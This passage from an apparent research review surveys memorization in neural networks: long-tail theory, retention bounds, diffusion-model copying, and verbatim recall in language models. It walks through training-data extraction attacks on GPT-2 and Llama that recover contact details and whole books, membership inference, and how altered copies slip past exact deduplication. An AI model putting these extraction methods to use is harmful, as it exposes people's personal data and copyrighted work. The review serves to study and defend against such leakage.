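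Some of the links are artefacts of how the datasets were assembled. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, and CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates. Memorizing such images raises a benchmark score but may be of little use elsewhere. More than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, though, and most of those pairs were similar pictures from different sources. The links are therefore good evidence that useful singletons exist, but they directly explain only a small part of the memorization. Nearly a third of ImageNet training images had high memorization scores, while fewer than 3% of test images were strongly linked to a training image.

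Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that required less computation on CIFAR-100. They trained one network on all the data, kept its internal representation of each image, and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. With this method, just 38 images had memorization scores of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. Most of the memorization apparently happened in the earlier layers, which produce the representations.

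### Keeping the examples but limiting memorization

Removing a picture also removes any general information it provides, so the removal tests cannot show that memorization itself was useful. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) kept all the pictures and tried to stop the network from memorizing them. They gave each training picture a second, random label and added a layer to predict it from the network's final features. If the layer predicts these labels correctly, the features must contain information specific to individual pictures. On ImageNet, it eventually predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, even though there were 100,000 possible labels.

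Becker and colleagues then penalized the network for features that made this possible. Test accuracy on the full ImageNet dataset rose by 1.5 percentage points to 68.5%. Accuracy fell on CIFAR-100, and the penalty did not help on small subsets of ImageNet. When the network was trained with the penalty on a version of ImageNet that has few pictures of many classes, it could no longer recognize the rare classes. They conclude that memorization helps mainly when a dataset has too few examples of some kinds, which agrees with Feldman's theorem.

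The improvement on full ImageNet does not necessarily contradict Feldman and Zhang's finding that memorized ImageNet pictures are useful, because the two studies measured different things. Becker and colleagues measured information about individual pictures in a network's final features, while Feldman and Zhang measured whether the network got a picture's label right only after training on it. The penalty also removed the picture-specific information only from the last layer, and the information increased in some earlier layers. When Becker and colleagues penalized every layer, they suppressed it throughout, but test accuracy no longer improved. Their ImageNet result is therefore weak evidence that memorization was harmful there, while the loss of the rare classes supports the theory more directly.

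### Language classification

*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (Zheng and Jiang, 2022) tested the theory on three text tasks: judging whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting questions and answers by topic. The film-review set, SST-2, had 6,920 training sentences, and the other two tasks each used a sample of 10,000 examples.

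Zheng and Jiang's memorization score estimates how much the probability of an example's correct label would fall if the example counted slightly less in training. This approximation needs only one trained model, but Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, note that such approximations become less accurate for deep networks. Zheng and Jiang tested the score on a set of images and found, as Feldman and Zhang had, that removing the highest-scoring examples lowered accuracy more than removing random ones.

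To measure how atypical a film-review sentence was, they used existing annotations that mark its phrases as positive or negative. Negative sentences usually contain few positive phrases, and positive sentences contain many. The sentences with high memorization scores were more mixed:

| Share of phrases that are positive | Negative sentences | Positive sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% by memorization score | 35.80% | 74.00% |
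| All sentences | 23.24% | 86.39% |
| Bottom 10% | 14.92% | 94.52% |

Many of the top-scoring sentences praised one aspect of a film and criticized another. In the second task, some top-scoring examples depended on rare pairs of words. One required the model to treat an iPod as an MP3 player, a pair that appeared only once in the training data.

Removing the highest-scoring 30% of film-review sentences reduced test accuracy by 1.44 percentage points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. In the other two tasks, removing high-scoring examples also hurt performance more than random removal. This supports the theory for text classification, but less strongly than the image results. The difference on film reviews is less than one point, and this kind of test cannot show whether individual training sentences helped with particular test sentences.

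### A simpler mathematical model

Feldman's theorem gives the increase in error from not fitting rare examples, but it doesn't show which algorithms will learn successfully. In *Long-Tail Theory under Gaussian Mixtures*, Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues (2023) calculated the error of two specific classifiers in a simple case. All the positive examples form one cluster. Most negative examples form a second cluster on one side of it, and the rest form a third on the other side.

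A linear classifier can draw only one straight boundary, so it cannot separate the positive cluster from both negative ones. If the two classes are equally common and the minority makes up a share r of the negative examples, the classifier's error stays at about r/2 or more, even with well-separated clusters and a large training set. For example, if r is 10%, the error is at least about 5%. A classifier that can fit a separate cluster to the minority does not have this minimum error. The difference in error between the two classifiers shrinks as the minority gets smaller.

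This result supports the claim that a model must be flexible enough to represent rare groups, which is weaker than the claim Bolatov and colleagues say it confirms, that accurate learning requires fitting rare examples. In their usual simulation, the minority cluster supplies about 350 of the 7,000 training examples, so it is not a singleton and the classifier can learn it as a pattern. They also give the better classifier the number of clusters, their width and the size of the minority. They acknowledge that this classifier is only as complex as the data require.

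They ran a related comparison on SST-2 between a full network and one in which they trained only the last layer. The full network made fewer errors, and its advantage shrank slightly as they removed the sentences with the highest memorization scores. This is consistent with the theory, though after enough removals the difference was no longer statistically significant.

### Benefits beyond the rare group

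In Feldman's theorem, a memorized example helps only with its own subpopulation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) shows that it can also help with new combinations of features. The paper proves this for a linear model in which each example combines a few features, some common and some rare. The common features appear often enough for the model to learn their effects accurately. When an example also contains one rare feature, the model can attribute the rest of the output to that feature. It can then predict the output for a combination of several rare features, even if it saw each of them only once and never together.

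They tested the idea with networks that add up the values of three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but ten unfamiliar characters, each with a value from 0 to 9, appeared exactly once in the training data. Each test example contained two of those characters. Networks that processed each image separately before adding had a test error of 0.14 to 0.18 when they fitted the training data almost perfectly. With strong weight decay, their training error rose only slightly, but their test error increased to between 0.64 and 2.87. A network that processed the three images together had a test error of about 23 with or without strong weight decay.

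If larger models combine memorized information in the same way, Feldman's calculation understates the value of some rare examples. But strong weight decay changes more than memorization, and the experiments used small networks and an artificial task. The last network's failure also shows that the benefit depends on a model's design.

### Whether useful examples really look like outliers

Feldman's argument depends on the claim that an algorithm cannot distinguish useful singletons from useless ones. Li and colleagues object that the theory and the scores based on it group valid atypical examples with noise and errors, even though memorizing the two has different effects. Usynin and colleagues describe how to separate them after training. Both have high memorization scores, but a useful example also improves the prediction for at least one test example. An algorithm cannot check this during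 training because it does not have the test data.

Other information available during training may help distinguish useful rare examples from outliers. Li and colleagues report that small deliberate distortions reduce accuracy less on valid rare examples than on outliers, and that separately trained models disagree about them less. Feldman's theorem excludes such clues because, in his basic model, the only evidence about a kind's frequency is how often it has appeared. Real photographs and sentences contain much more evidence. For example, a picture with no recognizable object is unlikely to represent a useful subpopulation. The theorem therefore shows why an algorithm without such information should memorize outliers along with useful rare examples, but an algorithm that uses it might achieve the same accuracy with less memorization.

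## From 2020: does the argument hold for models that generate?

Feldman's theorem concerns labels, which hold very little information. Picking one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes about 10 bits, while a photograph can take up hundreds of thousands. A classifier might therefore memorize the labels the theorem requires without storing most of any picture. The worry about generative models is that they store whole photographs or pages of text, and the theorem does not show that accuracy requires this.

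In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021) proved that accurate learning can require a model to keep nearly everything in a rare example, including details that are useless for the task. They proved this for two artificial tasks, one of which is a simplified version of what a language model does.

### Predicting the next bit

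The task has many subpopulations, each with its own reference string of d random bits. A training example consists of the subpopulation's number and a prefix of its string, with the next bit as the label. The prefix has a random length between 0 and d − 1. At test time the model receives a subpopulation's number and another prefix of random length, and has to predict the next bit.

Suppose that d is 8 and that subpopulation 52 has the string 01101001. Its only training example has the opening 01101 and the label 0, which together give the first six bits. If a test question gives the opening 011, the right answer is the fourth bit, 0. The bits are random, so neither the rest of the string nor any other subpopulation helps predict the fourth bit, and a model that had discarded it could only guess. A question can test any position, and the algorithm has no advance information about which, so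 it has to keep all six bits. It can only guess the seventh and eighth bits because the training example does not include them.

For one singleton, the bound is

retained information ≥ (d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2ε))

Here (d + 1)/2 is the average number of bits in a training example, counting the label. The term ε is the amount by which the model's error rate on that subpopulation exceeds the lowest possible rate. The function h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures uncertainty, and is 0 when p is 0 and 1 when p is one half. An optimal model has ε = 0 and must retain the whole example.

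The proof uses the fact that about half of all test questions fall within the stretch that the training example covered. The correct answer to each of those questions is the training bit. An overall excess error of ε means an error rate of at most 2ε on them, so someone who queried the model at every position would have, on average, at most h(2ε) bits of uncertainty left about each training bit.

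### A count of the bits

Take 10,000 training examples from 10,000 equally common subpopulations, with strings of 999 bits. The chance that a given subpopulation appears exactly once is about 1/e, or 37%. An optimal model must then retain:

- singletons: 10,000 / e ≈ 3,679
- bits per singleton, on average: (999 + 1) / 2 = 500
- total: 3,679 × 500 ≈ 1.84 million bits

If the model's overall error rate is one percentage point above the optimum, the bound still requires about 70% of this.

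So far all of this information is relevant, because the model is supposed to learn the reference strings. Brown and colleagues add irrelevant information by randomly flipping some bits of each example. A flipped bit is specific to one training example and doesn't help with new ones. But an algorithm with only one example of a reference string can't identify the flipped bits, so it keeps them all. The bound now counts only the information the model would reveal to an observer who already knew every reference string.

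If one bit in ten is flipped, each bit of an example carries h(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits of such noise, or about 235 bits per singleton. The bound subtracts 13 bits per singleton to allow for what the example reveals about which subpopulation it came from. An optimal model must therefore hold at least 814,000 bits of information about random errors in its training data.

This second guarantee falls from 814,000 bits to about 42,000 if the error rate is just one percentage point above the optimum. A real algorithm with that error rate might well retain far more, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

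### Recovering examples from a classifier

The other task, which is closer to labelling images, is to identify which subpopulation a string of d bits comes from. Each subpopulation fixes the bits at a small random set of positions, and the other bits are random in every example. Only the fixed positions matter, but a single example is not enough to identify them. Brown and colleagues proved that an accurate model must retain a constant share of all the bits in its singletons, and they conjecture that an optimal model must retain nearly all of them. With about log d examples from the same subpopulation, an algorithm could work out the fixed positions and keep just a few of them.

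They also tested whether an attacker could recover the training examples from a model. They trained simple classifiers on 500 examples of 1,000 bits each, with about 17% of the positions fixed. The attacker knew the label of a singleton and could see the class probabilities that the model gave to any input. The attack searched for the bit values that made that label most probable. It recovered every bit from a logistic regression model, and the better of two attacks recovered 97.7% from a small neural network. In one training run, the attack already recovered almost 90% of the singletons' bits while the network still misclassified nearly all new examples from singleton subpopulations.

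Both proofs assume that the subpopulations are independent, so that nothing in one helps with another. This is a strong assumption for language, where one document often makes another easier to predict. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of their results to hold without it, provided that each example mixes useful and useless information and the algorithm cannot tell which is which.

### More examples, less to retain

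The bound from 2021 counts only singletons, so it almost disappears when the dataset grows a little. With 92,000 examples from the same 10,000 subpopulations, only about nine singletons would remain. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, worked out what happens when a model has a few examples from each subpopulation.

In their main task, each example is a list of d numbers, and the model has to decide whether a new list belongs to a particular cluster or to the general background. Membership of the cluster shifts every number slightly, by too little to notice in any one of them. A simple method is to store the average of the n training examples from the cluster, multiply it by the new list number by number, and add up the products. If the model stores only ℓ of the d positions, then

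- total from a true member ≈ c × ℓ / √d
- typical random variation ≈ √(ℓ / n)
- ratio ≈ c × √(ℓn / d)

where c is a constant. The model can classify reliably only if the ratio is large enough, so ℓ must be roughly proportional to d/n. With one example, the model has to store a fixed share of all d positions, because each contributes a little evidence and it needs nearly all of the evidence. With ten examples, averaging removes some of the random variation and a tenth as many positions will do.

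This calculation covers only one method. Feldman and colleagues used a strong data processing inequality, which limits how much information survives a noisy step, to show that no algorithm can do much better. Two members of the cluster resemble each other only weakly, so at most a fraction of about n/d of the information a model retains about its training examples is also information about a new member. The model needs a constant amount of information about the new member to classify it accurately, so it must retain at least about d/n bits about its training examples. These bits exclude information about the cluster as a whole, so they are specific to the training examples.

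The need falls much faster in the task with fixed positions, as d/4ⁿ, because an algorithm can discard every position where two examples disagree. Going from one example to four reduces the need to a quarter in the first task and to a sixty-fourth in this one. These rates hold only while n is small compared with d. In a version of the first task that uses bits instead of real numbers, a model with somewhat more than √d examples can reconstruct the cluster's centre and needs to retain almost nothing about individual examples.

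"More examples" here means more independent examples. A model could average out the peculiarities of ten separately written reports of an event, but not those of ten copies of one report, since every copy has the same peculiarities. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect duplicates to reduce the need to memorize.

Feldman and colleagues argue that language models face many problems of this kind. A language model is a classifier that picks the next token, it represents similar contexts as nearby points, and many clusters of contexts are rare. The analogy is reasonable, but they do not measure how large these clusters are or how similar the contexts within them are, so their bounds do not give a number of bits for any real model.

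### Diffusion models and the level of noise

A diffusion model solves a prediction problem at each level of noise, although it does not classify anything. In *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026) applied Feldman's theorem to each level separately. At a given level, a model that fails to fit its singletons has extra error, and the amount depends on how many subpopulations are rare.

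Noise changes that number. A photograph of an unusual dog breed and one of a common breed are easy to tell apart when clean, but under heavy noise both are just vague dark shapes. The two subpopulations have in effect merged, and the merged group is as common as both together. In a simple mathematical case, two groups count as merged when

weight of the clean image ≤ tolerance / original distance between the groups

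where the distance runs from 0 for identical groups to 1 for groups with no overlap. Two groups at a distance of 0.5 merge, at a tolerance of 0.05, once the clean image has a weight of 0.1 or less in the noisy mixture. As more groups merge, fewer rare ones remain, and the penalty for not memorizing shrinks. At low noise the groups stay separate and the original argument applies.

This matters because the early, high-noise steps of generation determine a picture's overall composition, and the late, low-noise steps fill in fine detail. If a model needs to memorize only at low noise, it could copy the texture of a training photograph without reproducing the whole photograph.

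To try this, Shah and colleagues chose a threshold noise level and made one copy of every training image with that much noise. At noise levels above the threshold, they trained the model only on these noisy copies, with a corrected loss function that still teaches it to estimate clean images. Below the threshold, they trained on the clean images as usual. They reused the same noisy copies on every pass because fresh ones would have let the model average the noise away.

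They compared the results with those of standard training, choosing the threshold so that picture quality was roughly the same. In the table, a generated picture counts as a copy if a separate image-recognition network rates it as extremely similar to a training image. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures quality by comparing a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, and lower scores are better.

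| Training images | Copies, standard | Copies, new method | FID, standard | FID, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 300 | 56.56% | 9.64% | 25.10 | 23.91 |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 | 43.44% | 26.34% | 10.46 | 10.36 |
| Faces, 300 | 47.86% | 29.86% | 16.21 | 15.05 |
| Faces, 1,000 | 33.92% | 7.52% | 12.26 | 11.30 |
| Faces, 3,000 | 0.46% | 0.42% | 6.42 | 6.46 |
| Small ImageNet, 1,000 | 25.86% | 5.54% | 50.20 | 47.19 |
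| Small ImageNet, 3,000 | 6.08% | 4.02% | 40.66 | 39.87 |

Copying fell in every case, and quality stayed about the same or improved. Training on noisy images alone reduced copying on the 300 faces further, to 10.6%, but the FID rose to 27.92. This suggests that the clean images supply useful detail.

The benefit nearly vanished with 3,000 training faces, where standard training already produced few copies. It was also small when Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 10,000 captioned images. Their method lowered the average similarity between a generated picture and its nearest training image only from 0.378 to 0.373. A caption can lead the model to one particular training image, and adding noise to the images doesn't prevent this. Combining their method with an existing one that deals with captions lowered the average from 0.208 to 0.192.

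### Combining rare features

The bounds on retention treat each rare subpopulation as a separate problem. Experiments by Zhou and colleagues with sums of digits and unfamiliar characters showed that memorized features can also help when they appear in combinations that never occurred in training. Their theorem describes how accurate linear models can be on such combinations.

Suppose a model has learned that two common features add 2 and 3 to the output. If a training example with both of these features and one rare feature has an output of 9, the rare feature must add 4. When every training output contains random error with variance σ², the estimate for each rare feature includes the error from one output. Adding t of these estimates therefore gives an expected squared error of roughly tσ².

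The proof assumes that most examples have at most one rare feature. If two rare features always occurred together, the model could not separate their effects. Zhou and colleagues add that a rare feature that is mislabelled, or that happens to coincide with something irrelevant, would spoil every combination that includes it.

This model needs to keep one number for each rare feature. The models in the next-bit task had to keep hundreds of bits per example, because the rest of the data didn't indicate which bits were useful. A model must therefore retain more of a rare example when the rest of the data explains less of it. The theorem and the experiments concern small models that predict a number, and nobody has shown the same effect for the rare content in a large generative model.

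### Retaining and reciting

These theorems are about information, and none of them proves that a model must be able to reproduce its training data. Brown and colleagues note that their bounds do not settle whether a practical attacker could recover anything.

In the next-bit task, admittedly, an optimal model will output everything it has stored about a subpopulation if someone gives it the subpopulation's number and keeps adding each predicted bit to the opening. Language models generate text in the same way. But a small loss of accuracy is enough to prevent exact recitation. Suppose a developer alters the optimal model from the first count (the one without flipped bits) so that it answers wrongly at every fiftieth position of each singleton. It can then never produce 50 correct bits of a singleton in a row, so it would fail a verbatim test of that length. Its overall error rate rises by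 less than 0.4 percentage points, and by Brown and colleagues' bound it still retains at least 86% of the information in its singletons. Its output would also match the original in 49 places out of 50, so a reader would recognize it at once. Accuracy in this task therefore requires something close to recitation, though not the exact recitation that most tests look for.

Image generators are freer to leave out rare examples. A generator does well on a measure such as FID if its pictures resemble real ones as a group, so it loses little by never producing one particular rare photograph. The results of Shah and colleagues are consistent with this, but they measured only what the models produced. The models still trained on every clean image at low noise and may have retained a great deal about those images. The method also has no privacy guarantee.

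*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports similar evidence for text. Its diffusion models learned to generate Wikipedia text by filling in masked characters. Error on training text and on new text fell together at first, and the models began to copy passages only when the two diverged. Copying therefore did not cause the earlier improvement on new text. The models were small, and because the test looked for copied output, it could have missed rare details they had retained earlier.

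The answer also depends on what counts as memorization. Some theorists ask whether an observer who sees the model can pick out its training examples from a larger set. For certain problems, every sufficiently accurate algorithm produces models that let the observer identify most of them. Yet *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* (2025) shows that randomly projecting and compressing the model can turn an algorithm that memorizes in this sense into one that does not, with comparable generalization error. Generalization error here usually means the gap between performance on training data and on new data, so the two algorithms need not be equally accurate.

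Compressing a model or training it with differential privacy limits the information it can retain, so on tasks like those of Brown and colleagues, these methods must make the model somewhat less accurate on the rarest groups. An output filter that blocks copied passages avoids that loss but leaves the information in the model.

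## From 2021: repetition and verbatim recall in language models

The retention theorems do not determine how much training text a large language model will output. The first large-scale evidence came from an attack on GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019. The attack, published at a security conference in 2021, extracted the approximately 600 verbatim passages already mentioned.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated a very large number of samples from GPT-2, many without a prompt, and looked for those that GPT-2 predicted unusually well. Since repetitive text is also easy to predict, they compared GPT-2's error with other measures of predictability, such as a smaller model's error or the sample's size after ordinary file compression. They searched the web by hand for the highest-ranked samples, and OpenAI checked matches against the training data. Much of the extracted text was licences,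 code and other widely copied material, but it also included news stories, web addresses and people's contact details.

Some of the extracted strings occurred in only one training document, but a document can contain the same string many times. If a forum page shows the same signature, with a phone number, under each of a user's 40 posts, one pass over the page trains the model on that number 40 times. Some of GPT-2's single-document strings were repeated many times in this way, so they are weak evidence about memorization of text that occurs only once in training.

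### Counting copies

Web-scale datasets contain a lot of repeated text, because sites republish each other's articles and fill thousands of pages from one template. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, developed two ways to remove it. For exact repeats, they sorted every position in the dataset alphabetically by the text that follows it. This puts identical passages next to each other, so a program can find and remove repeated runs of 50 tokens or more. For near-duplicate documents, they used MinHash, which reduces each document to a short fingerprint and compares fingerprints to estimate how many short fragments two documents share. Removing exact repeats reduced verbatim memorization about tenfold, according to *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing repeats from the text that models receive as input.

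In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) attributed the success of attacks like the one on GPT-2 to repeated passages in the training data. They found that models generate heavily repeated passages far more often than passages with few copies, and they too recommended deduplication.

### Copies, model size and prompt length

An attacker who lacks the training data can find only some of what a model can reproduce. Carlini and colleagues therefore measured discoverable memorization in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters on The Pile, the 825-gigabyte public dataset of web pages, books and code that the models had trained on.

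A random sample of The Pile would contain hardly any heavily repeated passages, because they make up so little of it. Carlini and colleagues therefore grouped passages by number of copies, such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861, and drew 1,000 from each group. They did this for ten passage lengths, from 50 to 500 tokens, and tested about half a million passages in all.

The share of memorized passages grew log-linearly with model size, number of copies and prompt length:

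share memorized ≈ a + b × log(size, copies or prompt length)

The share of passages that models reproduced verbatim rose with model size, prompt length and the number of copies in the training data. For each factor, every doubling added roughly the same number of percentage points. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 points, and each doubling of the prompt's length added about 10. The trend for copies held from 2 to about 900. Models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, but they did reproduce some.

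These percentages come from a sample that deliberately contains a higher proportion of repeated text than the training set. A random sample, which gives a better estimate of the total, showed that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorized at least 1% of The Pile. That is a far larger share than the attack on GPT-2 could show, since 600 passages are a tiny part of a 40-gigabyte training set.

Because the trend is log-linear, partial deduplication also achieves little. If a passage has 800 copies, removing 400 lowers recall only about as much as going from eight copies to four. Carlini and colleagues add that differential privacy does not prevent memorization of heavily repeated text, because it limits the influence of each copy separately, and a thousand copies can still have a large combined effect.

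### Near-duplicates

Copy counts like these include only exact copies. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested whether slightly altered copies also contribute to memorization. They started from the "copyright trap", a unique passage that an author hides many times in a text to detect later whether a model has trained on it. Exact deduplication would remove such traps.

They generated 100 artificial passages of 100 tokens each and planted ten versions of each passage in a different public-domain book. One version was the original, and the other nine had some tokens replaced with plausible alternatives. They further trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters on the books, in a single pass, and used a membership inference attack to test whether the originals could be detected as training data. The attack divides the model's error on a passage by the error of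 another model that was not trained on it. The results below are AUC scores, which give the chance that the attack ranks a random planted passage above a random passage not in the training data, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Versions planted in the book | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine versions with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| The original and nine versions with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
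| The original only | 0.59 |

Nine exact copies raised the score by 0.31 over a single copy, and nine copies with 4 of their 100 tokens changed raised it by 0.28, or 90% as much. This is to be expected, because each altered copy still trains the model to predict the 96 unchanged tokens, mostly from nearly the same preceding text.

A later version of the study appeared in *Nature Communications* in January 2026. According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), near-duplicates with 10% of their text changed have 60–80% of the effect of exact copies, and those with half their text changed still have some effect.

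Changing a few tokens can defeat exact deduplication. If someone changes one token in each quarter of a 100-token passage, the longest unchanged run is at most 48 tokens, so a program that looks for repeated runs of 50 will not detect the duplicate. Shilov and colleagues found that spreading the changes out in this way reduced the number needed to avoid removal from eight to four.

Near-duplicates are also common in ordinary training data. Almost 30% of the repeated passages in The Pile had at least one near-duplicate that differed by at most four tokens, and 10% had as many near-duplicates as exact copies. A passage that Carlini and colleagues counted as having 10 copies might therefore have had 20 or more in effect. Some of the recall they found at low copy counts may come from uncounted near-duplicates.

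This may help explain why deduplication made little difference to the Pythia models. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) compared Pythia models trained on The Pile with others trained on a deduplicated version, and the second group reproduced only slightly less of its training text. The paper's explanation is that the second group was trained on its smaller dataset for one and a half passes, which brought back some repetition. The method of deduplication probably mattered too. Pythia's developers removed near-duplicate documents, which leaves repeated passages in documents that otherwise differ. A licence notice at the top of 10,000 different programs, for example, would remain in all of them.

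*Mosaic Memory* measured whether a passage left a trace in a model after further training on a small set of books. It did not test whether the model could recite the passage or whether near-duplicates have the same effect in a full training run.

### Planting text at random

Studies of naturally repeated text also have trouble isolating the effect of repetition, because a licence with thousands of copies differs from a letter with one copy in many other ways, some of which may affect memorization. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) addressed this by randomly choosing how many copies each text would have.

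They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of English web text. They inserted passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chats and test questions into the training data. Each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, though smaller collections used only some of these levels. Before inserting the texts, they removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with them to keep the counts accurate. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller training set. They also trained matching models without insertions for comparison.

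Texts with more copies were memorized more strongly on nearly all the tests. The number of copies was random, so this is direct evidence that repetition causes memorization. The larger models also needed fewer copies to memorize a text than the smaller ones did.

When a text appeared the same number of times, models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized it less than models trained on 100 billion. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the training set. If so, 256 copies among 500 billion tokens should have about the same effect as 51 copies among 100 billion. Because the experiment included only two training set sizes, it is better evidence that dilution occurs than that it follows this exact rule.

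Forgetting probably explains part of the effect, since a larger training set puts more text between one copy and the next. Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion parameters and inserted the planted texts during only part of training. When they inserted the texts only in the first quarter, the finished model showed no memorization of them, and tests of earlier versions showed that memorization had faded after the insertions stopped. A model given the texts only in the last quarter memorized them more than a model given the same copies throughout training.

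Wei and colleagues recommend diluting sensitive data and placing it early in training. Dilution may work less well in practice than in their experiment, where the larger training set contained no additional copies of the planted texts. A developer who collects five times as many web pages will also collect more copies of famous speeches and popular novels. Dilution should help most with text that exists in only a few places.

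The number of copies needed for memorization also depends on how it is measured. For the Wikipedia passages, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens had a measurably lower error on passages with four copies than on those with none, but verbatim recall showed no clear difference until 16 copies. A single copy raised accuracy on three of the sets of test questions.

Wei and colleagues also tested near-duplicates in full training runs, replacing exact copies of biographies and exam questions with reworded versions. The models could still supply personal details from the biographies. At high copy counts, the larger model trained on reworded biographies was better at doing this from a name alone than the model trained on exact copies, apparently because it had learned the facts in a form that was easier to use with new prompts. Exact deduplication would have missed these reworded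 biographies. Models trained on reworded exam questions, however, could not answer the originals.

### Recall rates in 2026

Developers now routinely deduplicate their training data, but recent models still reproduce some of it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, studied three models whose training data is public. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma with further training, two-thirds of it on Danish text. OLMo 3 has 32 billion parameters and was trained on about 6 trillion tokens, mostly from the web.

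They drew 1,000 random documents from each training set, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and sampled ten continuations. Between 1.0% and 2.2% of the continuations reproduced the document's next 50 tokens exactly, apart from spacing. The table shows how this rate varied with the number of times the exact 100-token passage occurred in the training set. The number of passages tested is in brackets.

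| Model and training text | 1 occurrence | 2–9 occurrences | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, English | 0.9% (938) | 1.1% (36) | 48.5% (26) |
| DFM Decoder, English | 0.8% (938) | 0.6% (36) | 45.0% (26) |
| DFM Decoder, Danish | 0.6% (941) | 4.4% (57) | 100.0% (2) |
| OLMo 3 | 0.2% (86) | 0.9% (703) | 2.8% (211) |

Some of these samples are very small. The 100% figure comes from two passages, and Comma's 1.1% represents about four continuations out of 360, which could all have come from the same passage. Comma's rate increases greatly at ten or more occurrences, but the data cannot show whether two to nine occurrences affect it.

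OLMo 3's rate for repeated text is much lower than Comma's. Dilution may be one reason, because ten copies are a much smaller share of OLMo 3's 6 trillion tokens than of Comma's 464 billion. The "10 or more" group is also very broad, so Comma's passages in that group may have had more copies.

Comma trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took it through its dataset more than four times on average, so it could see a passage several times even if the passage occurred only once in the dataset. It recalled such passages at a low rate, but they were so numerous that they account for about 40% of its exact continuations. Some of the recalled passages may have had near-duplicates or been easy to predict, though a model can also memorize text with few copies.

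Barmina and colleagues then counted any run of at least 50 tokens that matched any training document. This gives much higher rates, because a model that begins with the opening of one document often continues with text from another. They also tried everyday sentences as prompts, and no prompt at all:

| Model | Everyday sentence | Opening of a training document | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.9% | 13.6% | 17.7% |
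| OLMo 3 | 0.8% | 9.0% | 41.4% |

As with GPT-2, much of the text the models generated without a prompt was repeated boilerplate. Licences and code made up about half of Comma's longest matches, and code and coding exercises made up most of OLMo 3's. The first 50 tokens of a typical match occurred 25 times in Comma's training data and 18 times in OLMo 3's. All three are base models, without the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. That training could make such copying more or less common.

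### Whole books

An average recall rate can hide works that a model has memorized almost completely. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They chose half at random, and the other half included popular titles, obscure titles, and books by authors suing Meta over its use of their work.

They applied probabilistic extraction every ten characters through each book, using 50-token prompts and continuations. They then calculated the share of the book's characters that fell within at least one passage whose probability was above a chosen cut-off. With their usual cut-off of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but about 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

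The table uses stricter cut-offs to compare that book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors suing Meta. All three models were trained on Books3.

| Model | *Harry Potter*, 1% cut-off | *Harry Potter*, 50% cut-off | *Sandman Slim*, 1% cut-off | *Sandman Slim*, 50% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
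| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

Most of the 200 books were more like *Sandman Slim*, with less than 2% extractable at the usual cut-off even from Llama 3.1 70B. Larger models memorize more on average, but not for every book. At the 50% cut-off, for example, Pythia reproduced more of *Sandman Slim* than a Llama model nearly six times its size.

Cooper and colleagues also generated almost all of *Harry Potter* from its opening words, "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search, a decoding method that follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The program generated 50 tokens at a time, using the model's own output as the next prompt. Apart from the opening words, it supplied only the next chapter heading whenever the model would otherwise have stopped. This produced a near-exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Cooper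 and colleagues call this an extreme case.

Two checks suggest that the method does not count good guesses as memorization. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only a few parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, and those were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. When the Llama models were tested on a novel published after their training, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations were extractable.

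However, the method can miss memorized text when prompts are short. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from 50-token prompts and nearly 80% from 800-token prompts.

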